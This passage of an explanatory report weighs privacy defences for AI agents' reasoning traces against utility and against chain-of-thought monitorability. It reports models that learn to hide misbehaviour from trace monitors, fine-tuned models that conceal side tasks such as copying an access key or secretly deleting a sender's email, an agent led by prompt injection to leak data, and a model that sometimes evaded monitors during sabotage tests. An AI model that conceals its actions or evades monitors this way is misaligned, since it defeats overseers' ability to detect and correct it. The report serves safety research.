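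The detectors fail for different reasons. Rules work for data with a fixed format, which names and job titles lack. The judge can use context, but its performance depends heavily on the writing style of the model whose reasoning it checks. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning makes the detectors less accurate by placing personal data in altered contexts, though they did not test this. With only six models, the margins of error are wide, and the risk-weighted scores for GLiNER2 and Opus overlap too much to rank the two with confidence.

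A more basic gap for the diner is that none of the 11 types of data in the test concerns health. A rule can detect 16 digits, but a sentence about avoiding flashing lights reveals epilepsy without containing anything that looks like an identifier. The researchers also did not test deliberate evasion, such as the cipher that got past Rahman and Kim's filter.

### How much utility a private trace costs

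The defences differ too much in what they protect and how their developers tested them to be ranked by their percentages. The table includes any attack the researchers tried. None of the researchers tested a defence against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who changes the attack in response to the defence.

| Defence | What the researchers measured | Models | Attack tried | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
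| AirGapAgent | Private fields withheld from an outsider | Four commercial models from 2023–24 | Prewritten false contexts | 1 to 10 points lower |
| MINIM | Unneeded sensitive data sent to a server | A purpose-trained local model | None | Scored by needed screen elements kept |
| Das and colleagues: prompt | Private data in the trace | Five, 7B to 70B parameters | Fixed manipulative questions | From 2.4 points lower to 0.4 higher |
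| Das and colleagues: fine-tuning | Private data in the trace | The same five | Fixed manipulative questions | From 3.3 points lower to 0.4 higher |
| SALT | Traces with inappropriate data | Three, 1.5B to 32B | None | From 4.8 points lower to 3.1 higher |
| Staged Decoding | Secrets in the trace and answer | Six, 1.7B to 14B | Fixed extraction request | Mathematics 14 to 19 points lower; PasswordEval from 17 lower to 10 higher |
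| RANA | Private data in the answer | Eight, 8B to 671B | None | From 15 points lower to 5 higher |
| Ahrend and colleagues: detectors | Leaks caught in visible text | Text from six models | None | Not measured |

Two of these defences, RANA and Staged Decoding, have been compared on the same tests. Puerto and colleagues gave a version of RANA a list of the secrets in advance, so it redacted the trace perfectly. On PasswordEval, this version raised Qwen3 14B's privacy to 100% but lowered its utility from 73% to 65%. With Staged Decoding, privacy was 93% and utility rose to 83%. Across both privacy tests and all six models, perfect redaction reduced utility in 8 of 12 cases, so the loss can't be due only to detectors removing the wrong words.

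RANA reduced the utility of R1-Qwen-14B, R1-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B by an average of 10.7 points, almost exactly what they lost when Green and colleagues switched off their reasoning. The second figure comes from a smaller set of prompts, so the close match is partly luck. But it suggests that replacing the values in a trace can cancel most of the utility that reasoning adds on this kind of task. QwQ-32B, which looks values up in the profile, lost only 2 points with RANA.

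The performance a model loses when its trace is kept private probably varies. The loss is large when the model works from the values in its trace, or when training for privacy damages its reasoning in general. It is small when the model can consult the original data or doesn't need the data at all. A developer can limit the loss by withholding what the task doesn't need, letting the model use placeholders for the rest, and having software restore the real values only for the right recipient. Puerto and colleagues suggest layering defences in a similar way but did not measure how a combination performs.

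Most of the privacy gains deserve less weight because the trials did not include adaptive attacks. Prompts, steering, training and detectors could all weaken once an attacker adapts to them, as the protective system prompt for DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in Qu and colleagues' tests. Withholding information from the model is less vulnerable to such attacks, provided the attacker cannot influence what the minimiser selects, because a model cannot reveal a diagnosis that it never received and cannot infer.

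## What each defence costs in transparency

A defence that keeps a secret from an attacker may also stop others from checking what an agent did with it. If a user discovers that their agent told a restaurant about their epilepsy, the agent's reasoning trace may be the only record of why. Defences differ in how much of that trace they leave readable, and to whom.

### Who loses sight of the reasoning

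Users may want to know how an agent used their data, and developers need to find out why their agent made a mistake. The provider's safety staff look for misbehaviour across many customers, partly with monitors, automated systems that read traces and flag suspicious ones. Outside researchers want to check the provider's claims about its models.

The table shows what each group can read when the model runs on the provider's servers. A provider's contracts may let its staff read less, for instance if a customer has asked it to retain no data.

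| Form of the trace | User | Developer | Provider's safety staff | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | All of it, if the developer displays it | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Summary | The summary, if the developer displays it | The summary | The full trace | The summary |
| Encrypted block | Nothing | Nothing | The full trace | Nothing |
| Redacted | Text with placeholders | Text with placeholders, or everything if the developer does the redacting | The full trace until redaction | Text with placeholders |
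| Deleted | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever a monitor read before the deletion | Nothing |

Hiding a trace barely reduces what the provider's own staff can see. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors everything Astra writes when it uses tools inside OpenAI, including its reasoning, and runs a similar system on customers' agents that use tools. If the booking agent ran on Astra, OpenAI's monitor could probably read the line about epilepsy, while the diner and the developer could not. The developer would still pay for that line, because OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens they can't see, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*.

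### Reasons to hide the trace

Providers hide traces partly for competitive advantage, as OpenAI acknowledged with o1 in 2024, but also for safety. An open trace would expose harmful material that a model leaves out of its answer. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think hard about why some cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for car makers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning listed weaknesses that thieves exploit. Those weaknesses are already well known, but the same could happen with more dangerous questions. An open trace could also expose third-party records. For example, a hospital's assistant may look up a patient's diagnosis in its reasoning and rightly refuse to disclose it, but an open trace would reveal it anyway.

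OpenAI also said in 2024 that it wanted the option of monitoring the hidden trace. Monitoring is useful only if the trace has high monitorability, meaning that a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and why. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and independent institutes, warns that showing traces to users could put developers under pressure to train them to look safe, to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity. The traces might then stop revealing real problems. The paper does not recommend for or against showing them.

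Private data adds to that pressure. A company whose agent displayed its users' diagnoses would want to stop it quickly, and an obvious way would be to train the model not to write them in its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning trace lets the provider avoid this training. OpenAI's safety reason for hiding it also suited the company's commercial interests, which justifies some suspicion, but two years later OpenAI does monitor hidden reasoning, which it says takes significant computing power.

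### Reasons to let people read it

Panfilov and colleagues find evidence on both sides but, commercial motives aside, favour giving users the full text of the reasoning. Users cannot remove secrets they cannot see, and an encrypted block can carry an attacker's instructions without users noticing. At a minimum, the researchers want providers to tell users when personal information enters the hidden reasoning, which would need a more reliable detector than those Ahrend and colleagues tested.

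Panfilov and colleagues also argue that a provider's whole user base could oversee its models more broadly than a small group of safety researchers can. They offer no evidence that users would read traces or report what they found, and few people would read thousands of words about a restaurant booking. But users know things that the provider's staff don't. A monitor that looks for sabotage may not flag an agent that mentions a user's diagnosis to a restaurant, but the user would know at once that the restaurant didn't need that information.

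Developers could use open traces more systematically by running their own monitors. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This could help against some attacks on user secrets. Korbak and colleagues point out that models which fall for a prompt injection often reveal this in their reasoning, and give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A booking agent about to send a diagnosis because of an instruction on a restaurant's page might write something similar, and a developer's monitor with access to the trace could block the message. A developer who has only an encrypted block has to hope that the provider's monitor looks for such leaks.

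A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace because it can misreport the reasoning. But full traces can be hard to read. Some of the GPT-5 reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded consists of notes with words missing, a style they found more common in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. The weaker model that decoded it may have garbled some of it, although the decoded text matched the original in length. A researcher with enough time could still learn something from such a trace, but most users would not.

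As a compromise, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Rivals have less to gain from copying an outdated model, and its users and outside researchers could read its reasoning in full. The newest models would stay closed, however, and an old model's good record is weak evidence about its successor. The provider would also have to open only new traces, because publishing the old decryption keys would let anyone read the secrets in logs that are already online.

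### Why training the trace is contested

If a model learns to reason without writing secrets down, developers don't need to hide its trace to protect them. There is disagreement about whether the trace would still be informative.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace can reveal misbehaviour. Some tasks are too hard for a model unless it writes out intermediate steps, and on easier tasks models tend to write them out even when they don't need to. Leaking a diagnosis is an easy task, because an agent can copy "epilepsy" into a form without writing any steps first. A monitor that looks for such leaks therefore depends mostly on the model's habit of writing things down, which training can change.

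Much of the concern goes back to a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns to do whatever earns a good score. According to Puerto and colleagues, the result was that using a trace monitor in the scoring can teach a model to conceal misbehaviour instead of giving it up. A model that loses points for writing about a forbidden act can avoid the penalty by not committing the act, or by committing it without mentioning it.

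Privacy training aims to keep private information out of a model's reasoning trace, but leaving it out can hide whether the model used it. If a grader penalises every trace that contains the word "epilepsy", a model that ignores the diagnosis gets the same score as one that uses it without saying so. A model might be able to learn to omit the private detail while still writing down how it uses it, but a simple penalty doesn't teach that distinction.

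Korbak and colleagues add that training can affect the trace even if no grader reads it. The same parameters usually produce both the trace and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may make the trace look good too. Puerto and colleagues' Staged Decoding should reduce this effect because it switches off the answer adapter while the model reasons, but it still trains the trace directly with the other adapter.

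Two AI companies have accidentally exposed reasoning traces to graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a May 2026 report by Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning). Graders could read the reasoning during part of the training of several models, including in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant throughout the affected training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score.

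Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, they would make up 15 in a million of all attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its overall monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at about 3%.

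A tighter estimate would have required knowing the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. So even reviewers it had invited to comment could not fully check its conclusion.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause. He thinks a more likely cause is that Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so training on answers also affects its reasoning trace.

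These accidents are only mildly reassuring about privacy training. The OpenAI graders were meant to judge other things, and seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on their scores. A privacy grader would score the reasoning itself, which would put much stronger pressure on the model.

Puerto and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid this problem. Their models learned by imitating finished examples, so there was no monitor to fool and no reward for concealment. The examples also taught the models to follow a user's instructions, not to suppress any particular behaviour. This addresses the experiment by Baker and colleagues well, but it addresses the warning from Korbak and colleagues less fully, because that warning also covers training a trace to follow a certain style. Puerto and colleagues' main results don't include a test of monitorability, so they don't show whether the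 method avoided the harm.

### Tests on models that control their reasoning

Training of this kind gives a model more control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI researchers worry that a model with such control could make monitors unreliable by reshaping its reasoning when it knows somebody is watching. Models have had very little of this control so far, but it is easy to increase. In *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples. The models' average compliance in the trace rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on kinds of instruction that the examples had not covered.

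In October 2026, *The First Few Tokens Matter* still described it as an open question whether more control leads to lower monitorability. The best evidence came a month later, from Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. They took 15,000 mathematics problems that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had solved and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the reasoning in the voices of different characters, such as Sherlock Holmes. They then fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten traces, none of which involved hiding anything.

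To test the result, they gave the model a main task and a side task together, and showed a monitor only the main task and the model's trace. They scored monitorability as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of successful side tasks that the monitor caught, and TNR is the share of runs without a side task that it correctly cleared. The average score was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the fine-tuned one. When the researchers also told the fine-tuned model to hide its reasoning about the side task, the score fell to 0.22. If the monitor cleared 95% of innocent runs, these scores would mean that it caught about 99%, 72% and 23% of the side tasks.

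One example shows how privacy and monitorability can conflict. The main task was to add up some numbers, and the side task was to copy an invented access key into a file. The original model planned both tasks in its trace and wrote out the key. The fine-tuned model planned only the sum in its trace, then wrote a script that did both, though nobody had told it to hide anything. A privacy test that searched traces for secrets would score the fine-tuned model higher, even though a monitor would have caught the original model planning to copy the key.

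The loss was smaller when the side task was difficult. The fine-tuned model scored 0.07 below the original on physics questions that the model could not solve without writing out its reasoning, and 0.16 below on questions it could sometimes answer directly. Yong and colleagues gave the same training to a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, and tested it as an agent. Its monitorability was close to perfect on long tasks and lower on short ones. But in one case, while tidying a user's email rules, it secretly set one sender's messages to be deleted automatically and mentioned only the tidying in its reasoning. Passing a diagnosis to a restaurant would be a similarly short and easy step.

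Prompting reversed much of the loss. Telling the fine-tuned model to explain its reasoning about any hidden task or outside influence raised monitorability on most of the tests, in one case above the original model's level. A developer could combine such a prompt with privacy training, and ask the agent to explain what it does with each piece of data while naming only its type. Yong and colleagues did not test that combination, and they caution that their prompts are not a reliable defence against a model trying to evade the monitor.

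This is still indirect evidence about privacy training. Yong and colleagues tried up to 500 training configurations to get as much control as possible. Puerto and colleagues used at most 3,000 examples, and when Yong and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 1,000 examples each, their own produced more control. Puerto and colleagues' models have therefore probably lost less monitorability. Some loss is still likely, because both groups rewrote mathematical reasoning in new voices and styles and saw effects far beyond mathematics.

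Nobody appears to have directly measured how privacy training affects monitorability, although it would not be hard to do. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests, along with code for computing the score. A researcher could run them on an open-weight model before and after privacy training. If monitorability falls, developers might be able to restore it through further training that targets it, as described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026).

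The question is becoming more pressing because monitorability is already falling for other reasons. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A provider that added privacy training to a model like Astra would be starting with a model that is harder to monitor than tests on older models suggest.

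### What a redacted or deleted trace still shows

Redacting a finished trace can't teach the model to conceal anything, because it doesn't train the model. But it removes evidence, and how much depends on what replaces the private values. Suppose the booking agent told the restaurant about the diner's epilepsy, and the diner has asked the developer to find out why.

| Treatment | Text that remains | What the developer can learn |
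|---|---|---|
| None | "The user has epilepsy. The restaurant's page asks for medical conditions, so I will add it." | What the agent disclosed and why |
| Placeholder that names the type | "The user has HEALTH-CONDITION. The restaurant's page asks for medical conditions, so I will add it." | That the agent used health data, and why |
| Blank placeholder | "The user has REMOVED. The restaurant's page asks for medical conditions, so I will add it." | That it used a private fact, probably about health, and why |
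| Deletion | Nothing | What the form contained, if a copy of it survives |

With either placeholder, the developer can see that the restaurant's page influenced the agent, and can check the page for a prompt injection. After deletion, the developer cannot tell an attack from a misjudgement by the agent. If the agent had considered the diagnosis and left it out of the form, deletion would remove every sign that it had consulted health data.

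A placeholder that names the type of information removed protects the user slightly less than a blank one. A stranger who obtained a log with a health condition redacted this way would still learn that the user has one, and a nearby remark about flashing lights could reveal which. But blank placeholders make it harder to spot patterns, such as an agent consulting health data for tasks that never need it.

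*RedAct* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much information readers lose to redaction. It rewrote published agent traces to stop outsiders copying the procedures in them. Across 75 long tasks, this reduced copying while keeping the evidence that automatic verifiers needed. The result is encouraging, but it concerns proprietary skills rather than user data. Automatic verification is also easier than working out from a trace why an agent disclosed a secret.

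A provider can reduce the loss of transparency by running a monitor on the full trace before redacting or deleting it. But the monitor checks only for problems its designers thought of, and if the diner complains a month later, investigators can't go back to the full trace to check for anything else.

Withholding unneeded data from the model avoids most of these losses of transparency, because nobody has to hide or edit the trace, or specially train the model, to protect that data. However, the minimiser then decides what to share, so somebody would have to check its decisions. A list of the field names it released, without their values, would be much safer to keep than its reasoning, and would show the diner that the booking agent had received the card number and the age but not the diagnosis.
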